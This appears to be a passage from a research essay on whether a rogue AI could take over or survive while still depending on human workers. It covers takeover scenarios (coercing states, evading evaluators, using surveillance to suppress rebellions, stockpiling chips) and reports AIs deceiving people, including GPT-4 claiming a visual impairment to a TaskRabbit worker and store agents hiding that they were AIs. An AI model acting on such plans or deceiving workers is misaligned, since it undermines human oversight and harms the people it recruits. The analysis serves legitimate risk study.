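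Patel objected that no government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army, but then suggested that the AI could pretend to be a criminal gang in need of servers. Shulman replied that the AI could try many governments and combine its offers with threats against whole countries or individual leaders. If it had weapons that could kill most people, governments would also hesitate to destroy its servers. That would give it time to build robot infrastructure "that can survive independently of humanity", and it would need human workers only until then.

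His historical comparison is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. The Spanish were too few to win alone, but groups that already resented Aztec rule joined them, and local people made up the overwhelming majority of the forces that overthrew the empire. The Spanish gradually subjugated those allies too. Patel added the example of the British East India Company, which sided with some Indian kingdoms against others and slowly took over the subcontinent.

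These cases show that people will help a dangerous newcomer if they think doing so will help them against a rival. They are weaker evidence on whether an ally could supply what an AI needs. The Spanish mostly needed soldiers, porters and food, which their allies already had. An AI would need chips, and no single country makes all the equipment for producing advanced ones. A state that lags behind in AI will often lag behind in chips too. It could provide land, electricity and workers, but it probably couldn't carry out the most specialised stages of the supply loop.

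### Who makes which claim

Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Shulman all describe scenarios in which AI relies on humans temporarily. In Yudkowsky's scenario, this lasts about a week. In Karnofsky's, it lasts until the AIs have enough robots and weapons to overpower everyone, and in Shulman's, it lasts until the AIs' infrastructure can survive without people.

Shulman thinks this could happen before robots can run all of today's industry. A few isolated sites might be enough if they had very flexible manufacturing equipment, like a far more advanced 3D printer, and could make parts faster than their own wore out, an idea similar to NASA's lunar seed factory. He admits this is "a very extreme technological demand", and that with current technology the sites would have to be very large.

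Karnofsky's definition of defeat also allows for an AI that relies on human workers. He counts humanity as defeated if AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. In the last two cases, people could still be running the power stations, although he doesn't discuss how an AI would keep them at work.

Patel pointed out that poorly equipped insurgents beat the United States in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Shulman answered that the Americans could destroy any fixed position, but ethical, legal and reputational limits made local violence hard to suppress. He thinks an AI would be overwhelmingly strong at suppressing it. There are billions of smartphones with cameras and microphones, and an AI that controlled a territory could follow everything they recorded and respond to a rebellion immediately. Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies would be about one for every seventeen working-age people in the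 world.

Shulman was explaining how an AI could hold power after a government had surrendered, and he didn't say that it would still need people's work. But an AI could use the same surveillance to supervise workers. Armed drones are also easier to build than robots that can repair a transformer, so an AI might have automated guards long before it could do without human workers. People would still have to service the drones, which would give them some leverage over the guards too.

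Although Cotra's own milestone is self-sufficiency, she grants more directly than the other sources that AIs could stay in control while still depending on people. She adds that AIs could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what the AIs need, perhaps in secret, as the AI does in the scenario *AI 2027*.

Cotra calls lasting control plausible but doesn't explain how it would work, so her view is weak evidence that it would. Still, AIs might take control before they are self-sufficient, so a forecast of self-sufficiency gives the earliest date at which they could survive human extinction, not the earliest date of a takeover. Cotra says that people shouldn't wait for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place. She prefers to forecast self-sufficiency partly because it is unclear what would count as a takeover.

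The bridge claim and the standing claim also become harder to tell apart if robots take a long time. During a ten-year bridge, an AI could rely largely on people who already knew their jobs. If Lee's median estimate of fifty years is right, most of those people would retire before the robots were ready. The AI would have to make sure somebody trained their replacements and their society kept working. It would effectively be ruling human workers indefinitely. Anyone who expects slow progress in robotics therefore still needs an argument against the standing claim.

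Even the AI might not be able to tell when it no longer needs people. Cotra expects a period in which robots are common and AIs do most of the research, while people still do some tasks throughout the supply chain. During that period, it may be unclear how hard the remaining people would be to replace.

### From a few accomplices to a supply chain

Recruiting more accomplices does not by itself give a rogue AI a supply chain. A hundred people with bank accounts can rent a hundred buildings, but they still can't make a chip.

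Suppose a transformer fails at Karnofsky's headquarters. As long as nobody knows what the building is for, an ally can phone the manufacturer, which sends a crew to fit a new one. The AI benefits from a transformer factory, a steel mill and a copper mine just by paying the bill. If the manufacturer knows who the customer is and refuses, the AI has to find another transformer and its own crew to fit it. If everyone refuses, it eventually needs its own factory, with its own supplies of steel and copper. It then faces the problem AI Impacts described, of needing all the relevant people.

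The best reply is Shulman's main scenario, which needs hardly any recruitment. In it, AIs have taken control of the software people use to monitor and correct them, without anyone noticing. People keep building chip factories, computers and robots with the AIs' help, because companies want the profits and governments fear falling behind their rivals. The ordinary supply chain therefore builds the machines that will replace its workers. Eventually, a largely automated army disobeys a human order.

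This deals with the problem of scale, because the AI never has to persuade a miner or a chip engineer to join it. But it has to wait for people to choose full automation for their own reasons, and keep its secret until the automation is complete. Shulman thinks this would be astonishingly difficult while people were still training and evaluating the AIs. The AIs would have to keep producing whatever their evaluators rated highly, including good plans for suppressing a robot rebellion. At the time of the interview, he put the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five.

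Shulman suggests that some AIs might act early because they expect people to discover them, or because a newer generation of AIs is about to replace them. He concedes that the supply chain would then constrain them more, since large server sites are easy to identify and an AI is most vulnerable at the beginning. This is when an AI would need a deal with a state.

A state's big advantage over a collection of individual accomplices is that it already has a workforce. If an AI won over a few leaders, it could gain the use of power-station crews, builders and police who had never agreed to work for it and might not know they were doing so. Such workers often stay in their jobs when one government replaces another, which makes it more plausible that an AI could go from a few recruits to a few million workers.

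Shulman also argues that an AI would need fewer allies if it made each of them more effective. He recalls that American forces in the Iraq wars inflicted something like a hundred losses for each of their own, largely because their weapons were better aimed. But while an accurate missile can replace many inaccurate ones, even a technician with excellent instructions has to be at the pump to work on it. The AI's allies would need people at every site, and they would have to get anything they couldn't make themselves from countries that had refused the bargain.

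## How many people the supply loop needs

A rogue AI could perhaps recruit a thousand human workers one at a time, but if it needed ten million, it would have to keep something like a national economy running. In their Asterisk debate, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people probably sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed, though neither had a careful count to go by. They disagreed about how far the number could fall before robots can do everything.

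### A million people or a thousand

Cotra asked Lee to imagine a thousand people doing unskilled physical work for an AI population, wearing head cameras and earpieces through which the AI gave directions. Lee thought a society like this would need tens of millions of people. He thought it might be possible a decade or more before robots could do every job at a reasonable cost, although he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

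Cotra then explained that she was also imagining millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing odd jobs around them. Some almost fully automated factories already work like this. Lee still disagreed, because the remaining human tasks are spread across the world, in mines and forests, up telephone poles and in the crawl spaces under buildings, so the people who do them can't all live in one place. He had used the example of the mine in Chile to make this point. He didn't know whether the work would take millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people.

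Lee's argument implies a minimum number of workers that depends on the number of sites, however little work there is at each. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five full-time workers, allowing for weekends and holidays. One such post at each of the 400 or so sites on Globaia's map would take about 2,000 people, and one at each of 100,000 mines, substations and factories would take about half a million.

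However, an AI might not need so many places. It would only need enough copper for itself, which might come from one mine, and a single crew could travel between sites for repairs needed a few times a year. Some of Lee's examples also serve human customers, such as the cable that brings broadband to a house, which an AI has little use for. His argument is stronger for specialised inputs that come from only one or two places, since the AI can't choose a more convenient supplier.

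Lee also doubts that there would be a long period in which an AI needed only a thousand people. If a thousand bodies were enough, he says, the AI could use humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. Replacing all thousand every week would take 52,000 robots a year, not far above the top of Cotra's range for current production. But this assumes that the robots can do the jobs before they break down. The last jobs left to people may be ones that robot hands can't do at all, and more of the same robots wouldn't help with those.

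Cotra cares about the exact number because it affects whether an AI could take over. Once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of defectors or coerced workers could be enough. She would like somebody to track the number as it falls from a million to 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000.

The total number of workers might not fall steadily even if automation goes well. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire a person for the rest, and then expand. If machines took over 99% of the work while output grew a hundredfold, just as many people would be working as before. But the number of people per AI would have dropped by 99%, which would help a rogue AI that was willing to stay small.

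The number of people needed could also drop quickly. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was good enough. If a supplier was slow to automate, an AI company could try to do that supplier's work itself.

### Counting the workers

The people at a few important organisations are easier to count than everyone behind them. The table gives round figures for the mid-2020s, meant as background and only to show orders of magnitude. Those for data centres and power plants are typical values that vary a lot between sites. TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

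| Part of the supply loop | Approximate workforce | Who is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One large data centre, once built | 50 to a few hundred | Construction crews; makers of servers, pumps and generators |
| Gas power plant, per gigawatt | A few dozen | Gas-field and pipeline workers; turbine makers; grid crews |
| Nuclear power plant, per gigawatt | 500 to 800 | Uranium miners and fuel makers; extra crews for refuelling |
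| TSMC | More than 80,000 | Makers of memory chips, silicon wafers and chemicals |
| ASML | More than 40,000 | Makers of the other machines in a fab |
| ASML's suppliers | About 5,000 firms, total workforce unclear | The suppliers' own suppliers |

TSMC and ASML together employ roughly 125,000 people. Ten gigawatts of data centres running on nuclear power would add at most 8,000 power-plant workers and perhaps a few thousand data-centre workers. The total is below 150,000, so Cotra's guess is around a hundred times larger. Some of these people don't work on AI, because TSMC also makes chips for phones and cars.

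Most of the people in Cotra's estimate must therefore be outside the table. They include miners, sailors, chemical workers and the staff of thousands of parts makers. The table also omits everyone who supports the workers. An ASML engineer needs food, a house, a road to work, a doctor and years of training. If three-quarters of a society's work goes into supporting its own people, a million workers in the supply loop would require another three million support workers.

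Spending gives another rough check on the guess. The world produces around $30,000 a year per worker, so an industry that spent $1 trillion a year would buy the work of about 33 million people. The number would be smaller for AI, because the money goes mostly to companies that produce far more per worker than average. Tens of millions is therefore a plausible count of everyone involved, including the many people who spend only a small part of their time on anything that ends up in a data centre, but it may be too high as a count of full-time jobs.

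How many of these people an AI needs depends on the length of time considered, and so does the answer to Cotra's question of how many people could drop dead today without affecting the AIs. An AI could lose every school that trains engineers and be unaffected for years, but losing the night shift at a power station would affect it almost immediately.

### Workers an AI would have to recruit

While markets stay open to it, an AI can depend on the work of tens of millions of people, as with the replacement transformer at Karnofsky's headquarters, but recruit only the few who sign contracts or do jobs it can't openly buy. Lee's mine is then no obstacle, because the mining company already has somebody there and will sell copper to anyone who pays. If suppliers refused to sell to it, the AI would have to recruit closer to the full number of people it depends on, minus those whose work its stockpiles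 could cover.

This makes it hard to judge the danger from a fall in the number of people needed. An AI with access to open markets might do well even if it needed 50 million people, while one that had lost its suppliers might fail even if it needed only 50,000, because they would have to be particular people in particular places.

If the supply loop needed only 1,000 workers, paying them $100,000 each would cost $100 million a year, which a medium-sized company could manage. A million workers would cost $100 billion, and 20 million would cost $2 trillion. Shulman thought tens of billions of dollars was too little to build a nation's military, but it would pay several hundred thousand people for one year.

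The $100,000 is only a round number. It is far more than most miners earn, but an engineer who knew she was committing a serious crime might want much more. Wages also leave out the equipment. Paying all of TSMC's staff at this rate would cost about $8 billion a year, but they would also need fabs, and a single advanced fab costs more than that to build.

Buying finished goods is much cheaper than employing everyone who makes them. Someone who buys a GPU pays for a tiny part of an ASML engineer's year, because other customers pay for the rest. A rogue AI that employed her itself would have to pay her whole salary, however few chips it wanted. Losing access to markets would therefore increase both the number of people the AI had to recruit and the amount it spent on each chip.

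### How long the chips last

An AI that lost its chip supply could keep running until too many of its existing chips had failed. Estimates of how long that would take vary widely. The AI Impacts figure for GPUs is five to seven years. People who argue that an AI could outlive humanity sometimes say decades, reasoning that an AI that couldn't buy more GPUs would keep its existing ones clean and run them much cooler than normal.

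Anton Shilov reported a much shorter estimate in Tom's Hardware, that data-centre GPUs might last only one to three years under heavy use. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces this to an anonymous investor's social media post, which quoted an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke thinks the architect was probably speaking in a paid interview, where sounding confident helps to get more work. He also points out that Google says it runs eight-year-old AI chips of its own design at full utilisation. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, GPUs that Nvidia introduced in 2020.

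Some short estimates describe how long a chip makes money, not how long it works. Fortune (2026) cites figures showing that Nvidia's H100, a newer GPU, earned $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an old chip can become worthless when its electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output. A rogue AI that supported itself by selling services would face this problem too, because its competitors would have better chips. An AI cut off from the market would have no newer chips to switch to, so it would keep the old ones running until they broke.

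The best long-term record of GPU failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 2012 to 2019. Two studies differ widely on how often its GPUs failed. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an average of about 2.8 years before failure, or 0.3 failures per GPU per year. At that rate, about five in six GPUs would fail within six years. But *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of GPU failures, counts 1,127 GPUs that lost their connection to the computer and 3,093 with serious memory errors, together about 22% of the 19,319 units, including replacements.

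The 22% probably understates the risk over six years, because Titan's operators replaced many GPUs partway through and no one observed the new ones for that long. The 2.8-year average is also misleading if it leaves out GPUs that were still working at the end. If all the units had run for six years, 22% would mean a loss of about 4% a year. The true rate was presumably higher, but it's hard to see how it could have been close to 30% across the whole machine.

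Temperature made a big difference to how long Titan's GPUs lasted. Titan blew cold air upwards through three stacked cages of GPUs, and *SSH-Net* finds that those in the top cage failed sooner. Goedecke looks at the bottom cage, where more than 95% survived for three years. After six years, over 90% of the GPUs in the coolest positions were still working, compared with just over 60% in the highest ones. That means losses of less than 2% and about 8% a year, respectively. This supports the idea that an AI could make its chips last longer by cooling them well, though newer GPUs draw much more power and so may not last as long as Titan's did.

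### Failures in newer data centres

Failures are common in recent AI data centres, but most don't destroy a chip. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a group of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in which engineers recorded 17 failures over 55 days. Ten were faults that the GPUs reported, equivalent to about 13 per hundred GPUs each year. The standard response to every type of fault among those ten was to reset the GPU, reboot its server or restart the program. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times engineers left a server out of a job.

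*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a much larger training run at Meta, which used about 32,000 GPUs. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is roughly ten interruptions a year for every hundred GPUs. Hardware problems caused 78% of them, or about eight. Faults in the GPUs' own memory, processors and heat sensors caused about three of those eight.

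The failure rate seems to rise with scale. With 100,000 GPUs, Meta had a failure every 18 minutes, or about 29 a year per hundred GPUs. Failures are a serious problem for training because the usual method makes every GPU wait when one stops. An AI that only needed to keep running could spread its copies across many separate servers, so that a failure in one would leave the rest working.

Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, followed 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois for 855 days. The average server was available 99.5% of the time. Some faults needed a full reboot, and one of these recoveries took 23 hours. Staff replaced GPUs that kept producing errors. The whole system also went down eight times. The causes were a tornado that disturbed the power supply, problems with file storage and the network, and planned maintenance,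 not GPU faults.

The most worrying figure for an AI without suppliers is the hardware failure rate of 2% to 5% a month that IBM saw in its AI data centres, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Many of those failures needed repair by the vendor. If all of them were permanent, half the hardware would be gone in about one to three years. They weren't all permanent, but an AI would lose vendor repairs if companies stopped dealing with it.

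All these records come from places where people were changing filters, replacing fans and watching for leaks, so they don't show how long the same chips would survive without that work.

### How long half the chips would last

If a constant fraction *f* of the remaining chips fails permanently each year, the fraction left after *t* years is (1 − *f*)^*t*. Half are left after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − *f*) years. The 3% and 8% rates below are illustrative. They fall within the range for Titan's bottom cage, but nobody has measured either as the permanent loss rate of a modern AI data centre. The 30% row uses *GATE*'s figure without adjustment.

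| Chips lost each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Half left after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% (illustrative) | 86% | 74% | 54% | About 23 years |
| 8% (illustrative) | 66% | 43% | 19% | About 8 years |
| 30% (*GATE*) | 17% | 3% | Less than 0.1% | About 2 years |

The formula assumes that a chip is as likely to fail in its fifteenth year as in its first. Real chips wear out, so failures might become much more common with age. Titan ran for only about seven years, and the large data centres for modern AI are younger, so the 23-year figure goes far beyond the evidence. The eight-year figure is much closer to what people have observed.

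Losing half the chips wouldn't necessarily be a disaster for the AI. Karnofsky's scenario has about 300 million copies running at once, and a tenth of the hardware would still run 30 million. At a loss rate of 8% a year, it would take almost 28 years to get down to a tenth of the chips. The AI could also take working parts from broken servers, and more efficient software would let it run more copies on the remaining chips.

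Other equipment might fail long before the chips do. A supply of chips that lasts for decades is useless if the cooling pumps last for three years and the AI has no spares. Guesses about how long the electric grid would work without its staff range from days to months. Solar panels can last about 30 years and need no fuel, but a data centre that ran on them would need batteries at night, and somebody or something would have to replace the batteries and the electronics.

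### A smaller crew for a while

A long chip buffer would greatly reduce the number of people an AI needed at first. For several years it could do without TSMC, ASML and their suppliers, as long as it didn't want to grow. It would still need people to run its power stations and repair its data centres. A one-gigawatt site with its own nuclear plant would need a crew of about a thousand, judging by the table's figures.

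Cotra also suggested a thousand people, a number Lee rejected, but Cotra was asking about a population of AIs that could keep going. The thousand people here could keep only one site running, and only for a limited time. They would include reactor operators and high-voltage electricians, who are hard to replace. Reactors usually need new fuel every 18 to 24 months, so the AI would have to store fuel in advance or find a supplier. A gas plant would need only a few dozen staff on site, but it would depend on a pipeline that people elsewhere could shut off.

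Some people think an AI could rebuild industry from an even smaller base. In their scenario, an AI about as clever as John von Neumann starts with one chip, a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. It collects more chips and panels from abandoned buildings, and the robots build and repair one another. It could eventually make new chips with electron-beam lithography, which draws circuits with a beam of electrons. This is much slower than ASML's method, but the machines are simpler, so the AI could make up for the slowness by using millions of them.

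The AI wouldn't have to copy today's supply chain, which companies designed to make chips cheaply in an economy full of people. But an alternative that used millions of simple machines would rely on robots that could do skilled repairs from the start, and the machines would still need raw materials, power and maintenance. If the robots weren't good enough, recruited humans would have to do that work, and a method that used more machines might need more people.

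An AI that expected to lose its suppliers could also prepare by buying more chips than it needed while companies would still sell to it. If chips fail at a constant rate, starting with twice as many extends the buffer by one half-life, which is about 8 years if 8% fail each year and 23 years if 3% do. The AI would also have to buy spare pumps, transformers and batteries to keep the chips running that long.

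## Whether AI instructions can replace skilled workers

A rogue AI could find workers much more easily if it could talk untrained people through repairs using a camera and an earpiece. It could then recruit almost anyone and replace whoever quit. Otherwise, it would need particular experts, who would have a lot of leverage because nobody could take over if they refused to work.

### If every chip worker vanished

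In his debate with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as the settings that stop one machine from causing a particular fault. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that workers learned it from experience and haven't written it down.

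Patel, Lee and Koch (2025) also say "decades" in *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (this is a different Patel and Lee). They mean rebuilding advanced chip making from zero, which seems to include the factories, so their case is worse than the one in the thought experiment. Neither estimate comes with a calculation.

Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on the tacit knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese worker's job is profitable. She adds that AIs may become good enough at learning in general to pick up the job by reading the textbooks, doing it badly at first and improving by trial and error.

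The reply about training applies only where someone has a reason to do the training. Chip companies do, since they can't expand fast enough to meet the demand Cotra expects. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the incentive may be weaker for the many suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs, but this doesn't help an AI that needs people because such robots aren't available yet.

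Learning by trial and error is harder in a fab than in most workplaces. A badly dug trench can still be usable, but an advanced chip goes through roughly a thousand steps, and a serious mistake at any of them can ruin it. If each step worked 99.9% of the time, about 37% of chips would survive all thousand. At 99%, about one in 23,000 would.

The whole process takes roughly three months, so an AI that learned only from finished chips, one fix at a time, would get about four attempts a year. In practice it would learn faster, because fabs take measurements during production and can test many variations at once. A TSMC job advertisement describes engineers who analyse these measurements, along with electrical data from the end of the line, to find the cause of a problem. An AI could do that analysis without a body. An estimate of decades therefore looks too long for a very capable AI, although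 each failed attempt would use up silicon and chemicals that it might not be able to replace.

Lee's scenario is also harsher than the one most rogue AIs would face. Unless an AI had killed the chip workers, it could film them, read their maintenance records and ask them questions.

### AI-directed labour as a first phase

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), of the research group Forethought, are much more optimistic about what AI instructions could do. In *The Industrial Explosion*, they say they think advanced AI could make physical industry grow extremely fast, in three phases. The first is human labour directed by AI, followed by fully autonomous robot factories and then nanotechnology. In the first phase, workers would wear phones or other sensors, and the AI would watch what they did, advise each of them in real time and use the data to reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect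 AI-directed labour to come first because it needs only better software.

They guess that it would increase physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

- about 2 times from making ordinary workers as productive as the best ones
- about 3 times from running every organisation as well as the best firms
- about 2 times from office workers moving into manual jobs, once AI can do their old ones

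That makes 12, which they round to 10. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

The first two gains come from studies of people and firms already doing the work. Within a firm, for example, the best workers produce perhaps 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker. This suggests how much an average welder might improve with perfect advice, but not whether someone who has never welded could do the job. Even if the tenfold estimate is right, an AI might still need experienced people for the hardest work.

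Carl Shulman makes the stronger claim that AI could supply the skill itself. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described an "AI coach" that would let someone on a very low wage become highly productive "by just being the hands for an AI". He suggested that typical productivity around the world might rise fivefold or tenfold, ignoring the time needed to build new tools for everyone. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he applied the idea to the chip industry. He argued that TSMC and ASML find it hard to expand their workforces because people lack the skills and training, not because there are too few people. In his view, the shortage would go away if people served as arms and legs for AIs with the skills of the best engineers.

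Shulman and Lee therefore agree that skill is the scarce input in chip making, but they disagree about whether an AI would have it. Even an AI that had the skill might not be able to pass all of it on through instructions. An engineer who knows which setting prevents a fault can tell a novice to change it, but a welder can't give a novice a steady hand by explaining what to do.

### What guided novices have managed

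Some experiments have tested AI guidance on physical tasks. In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions*, Frederiksen (2026) studied robots that get repaired by talking a person through the job. Twenty volunteers at a university were each given a wooden box with ten numbered wires. They told the AI whether a sticker on the box was blue or green, and it told them which wires to connect. A lamp came on when they had connected the right four.

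Nineteen of the twenty volunteers succeeded. The AI used fairly small models that anyone can download, so a rogue AI wouldn't need to be very advanced to guide people through a job like this. But the job was about as easy as a repair can be, since wrong connections did no harm and the lamp showed when the work was finished. Volunteers still needed about 20 exchanges with the AI on average, when 9 would have been enough. The study also had no comparison group using a printed sheet of instructions, which might have worked just as well.

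*Lost in Instructions* (2026) tested a much harder arrangement, in which blind participants assembled and troubleshot products using instructions rewritten by AI. They got less than half of the work right and spent a lot of their time dealing with failures of the AI tools. The tools sometimes reported that a photo was cut off without explaining how to fix it, and participants' hands blocked the camera. A sighted worker could check most things herself. But if she didn't know what a worn bearing looked like, the AI would have to detect it through her camera, and her hands would block the view too.

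Companies already use smart glasses to show workers instructions. According to *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the technology, the glasses help people learn assembly procedures, but companies struggle to write the instructions, track the parts and fit the system into production. A capable AI could probably write the instructions itself. Another survey, *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), argues that a credible claim of success should be based on tests with different workstations and teams, including how often work has to be redone. A rogue AI would need similarly varied tests, because success at one workbench is weak evidence that the same method would work in a power station.

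The largest test of AI help with difficult manual work is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of biology tasks to work on alone for eight weeks. Everyone had the internet, and half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025. Nobody gave them a procedure to follow, and the people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

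Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it, so they underestimated how hard the work would be for beginners in both groups.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise bad advice or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching somebody work with their hands teaches things that text doesn't. An AI with excellent written knowledge of a job therefore may not be able to get a beginner through it.

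The trial is weaker evidence against the claim that an AI could replace skilled workers by directing people through cameras. Participants had to decide when to consult the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture. An AI watching through a head camera could interrupt as soon as it saw a mistake. The models tested are also more than a year old. Participants had only 39 four-hour sessions, about four weeks of full-time work, which is very little time to learn a trade.

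### Staffing a fab in Arizona

TSMC's plant near Phoenix, Arizona, shows how long it takes to transfer chip-making skills even when a company has the experts and wants to share what they know. The company welcomed its first 250 or so employees for the plant in 2021, according to GPEC's *TSMC hires first recruiting class of 250 employees* (2021). Reading manuals wasn't enough to prepare the engineers. Some trained in Taiwan for a year and a half, according to the hardware site Wccftech, and AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022) describes several hundred young Americans training at a working fab in Tainan.

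The plant still fell about a year behind schedule. TSMC's chairman blamed a shortage of workers who knew how to install equipment in a fab, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Postpones Mass Production at Arizona Fab to 2025*. The company said it needed to send more than 1,000 skilled workers from Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *50% of TSMC's Arizona employees are from Taiwan, despite recent controversies*. Arizona unions objected that these workers were taking local jobs, so the shortage may have been partly a dispute about whom TSMC wanted to hire. About half of the plant's 2,200 staff came from Taiwan at the time.

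By May 2025, TSMC's Arizona plant had 3,000 employees, more than half of them American hires. Axios' *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona* (2025) reports that most of the Taiwanese employees were there temporarily to train new staff. A year later, TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) reported that over 1,000 Taiwanese engineers were nearing the end of three-year postings and that the local labour shortage would probably continue.

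Even so, the plant works well. In 2024 its chief executive said that its early yield, the share of chips that work, was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues point out that TSMC had used the process in Taiwan for more than two years and had worked out the best settings before moving it. The Arizona plant also started with small chips, which are easier to make than large AI chips. A TSMC venture begun in Washington state in 1996 took four years to run normally.

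The Arizona plant partly supports Lee, because a company with money, the right machines and a strong incentive to succeed still sent over a thousand experts. But it also suggests that decades is too long an estimate when some experts are available to teach. Within about five years of the first hires, the plant was mass-producing chips with a workforce that included many newcomers. The company also transferred its settings successfully, so at least some of the knowledge Lee describes can already be copied. An AI with access to the company's files might be able to copy it too.

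The case doesn't show how far an AI could replace the visiting trainers. Most TSMC workers are engineers, who need degrees, or technicians, who don't, according to Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC increases Arizona internships to feed its Phoenix fabs* describes an Arizona apprenticeship programme that aims to certify technicians through a 15-week course. An AI might do much of the engineers' analysis itself and direct people with a few months' training to do the physical work. If its existing chips lasted several years, those people would have time to learn on the job.

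### Jobs a guided novice could do

A novice following an AI's instructions through an earpiece could probably replace a failed server, change an air filter, clean solar panels or carry parts to a robot. These jobs need little practice, and mistakes are usually easy to see. They may also make up much of the work left for humans in a highly automated supply chain, because a task can be hard to automate without requiring an expert. Handling a floppy cable, for example, is hard for robots but easy for almost any adult.

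Welding, pipefitting and electrical work are harder for novices. An AI could tell an apprentice what to do and correct her mistakes, but she would still need hands-on practice. Apprenticeships in these trades often last three to five years. An AI coach might shorten that considerably, especially if it taught people only the few repairs it needed. High-voltage work would remain dangerous for beginners, since one error can kill the worker or destroy a transformer that the AI can't replace.

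AI guidance looks least useful for installing a lithography machine, starting up a new chip-making process or handling an emergency at a reactor. In a chip factory, a mistake can stay hidden until it ruins a large batch of chips. In a reactor control room, operators may not have time to wait for an explanation. For these jobs, an AI would need experienced people, or machines that had already learned from them.

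Guided novices would also depend on a working connection. *From Seeing to Acting* lists recovery from network failures among the things companies should measure when they test smart glasses. This dependence could be a serious weakness for a rogue AI, because people could jam the signal or cut the cable. A novice repairing a transformer would then not know what to do next, whereas an experienced electrician would.

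## Whether an AI could recruit people without being found out

Workers can only refuse to help a rogue AI if they know they are working for one. Until the AI is discovered, the police and its developers have no reason to step in either. An AI that stayed hidden could therefore use people's labour without having to overcome their power to withhold it.

A rogue AI could let a worker know that an AI had hired her, as long as it hid that it was acting against its developers. That may be getting easier to hide, because people have begun to take jobs from AIs openly.

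### AIs that have hired people

The best-known early case comes from safety tests that OpenAI described when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. In one exercise, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a visual impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

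A researcher used the websites on GPT-4's behalf and gave it hints, including the idea of using TaskRabbit. The episode is therefore better evidence that the model would lie to a worker than that it could hire one by itself. The job was also small, and the worker had little reason to question the model's answer.

By early 2026 an AI agent could handle much more of the transaction. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to see where the agents fail, gave its office agent, Bengt, full internet access and told it to get a gym assembled. By the end of the week a man had come to assemble it. Bengt phoned him with instructions, watched his progress through a camera, paid him ten times the minimum wage and left a good review.

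Bengt didn't tell the man that it was an AI or that it was watching. When the lab called him afterwards, he said he had already guessed it was an AI because it sounded like a bot on the phone. He thought it was funny and had no complaints. Being found out within one phone call made no difference, because the work was legal and the pay was good.

Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a later, longer experiment by Andon Labs, whose founders took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and instructions to run the business. According to The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?*, Luna posted job listings online within five minutes. It offered work to about half of the people it interviewed, some of whom reportedly didn't realise they were talking to an AI.

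The interviews lasted five to 15 minutes, as The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports, and Luna didn't always disclose that it was an AI unless asked. It said being AI-run was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because that might put off good applicants. One of the two people it hired asked whether he would speak to a human at any point in the process. Luna told him no, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), and he took the job anyway.

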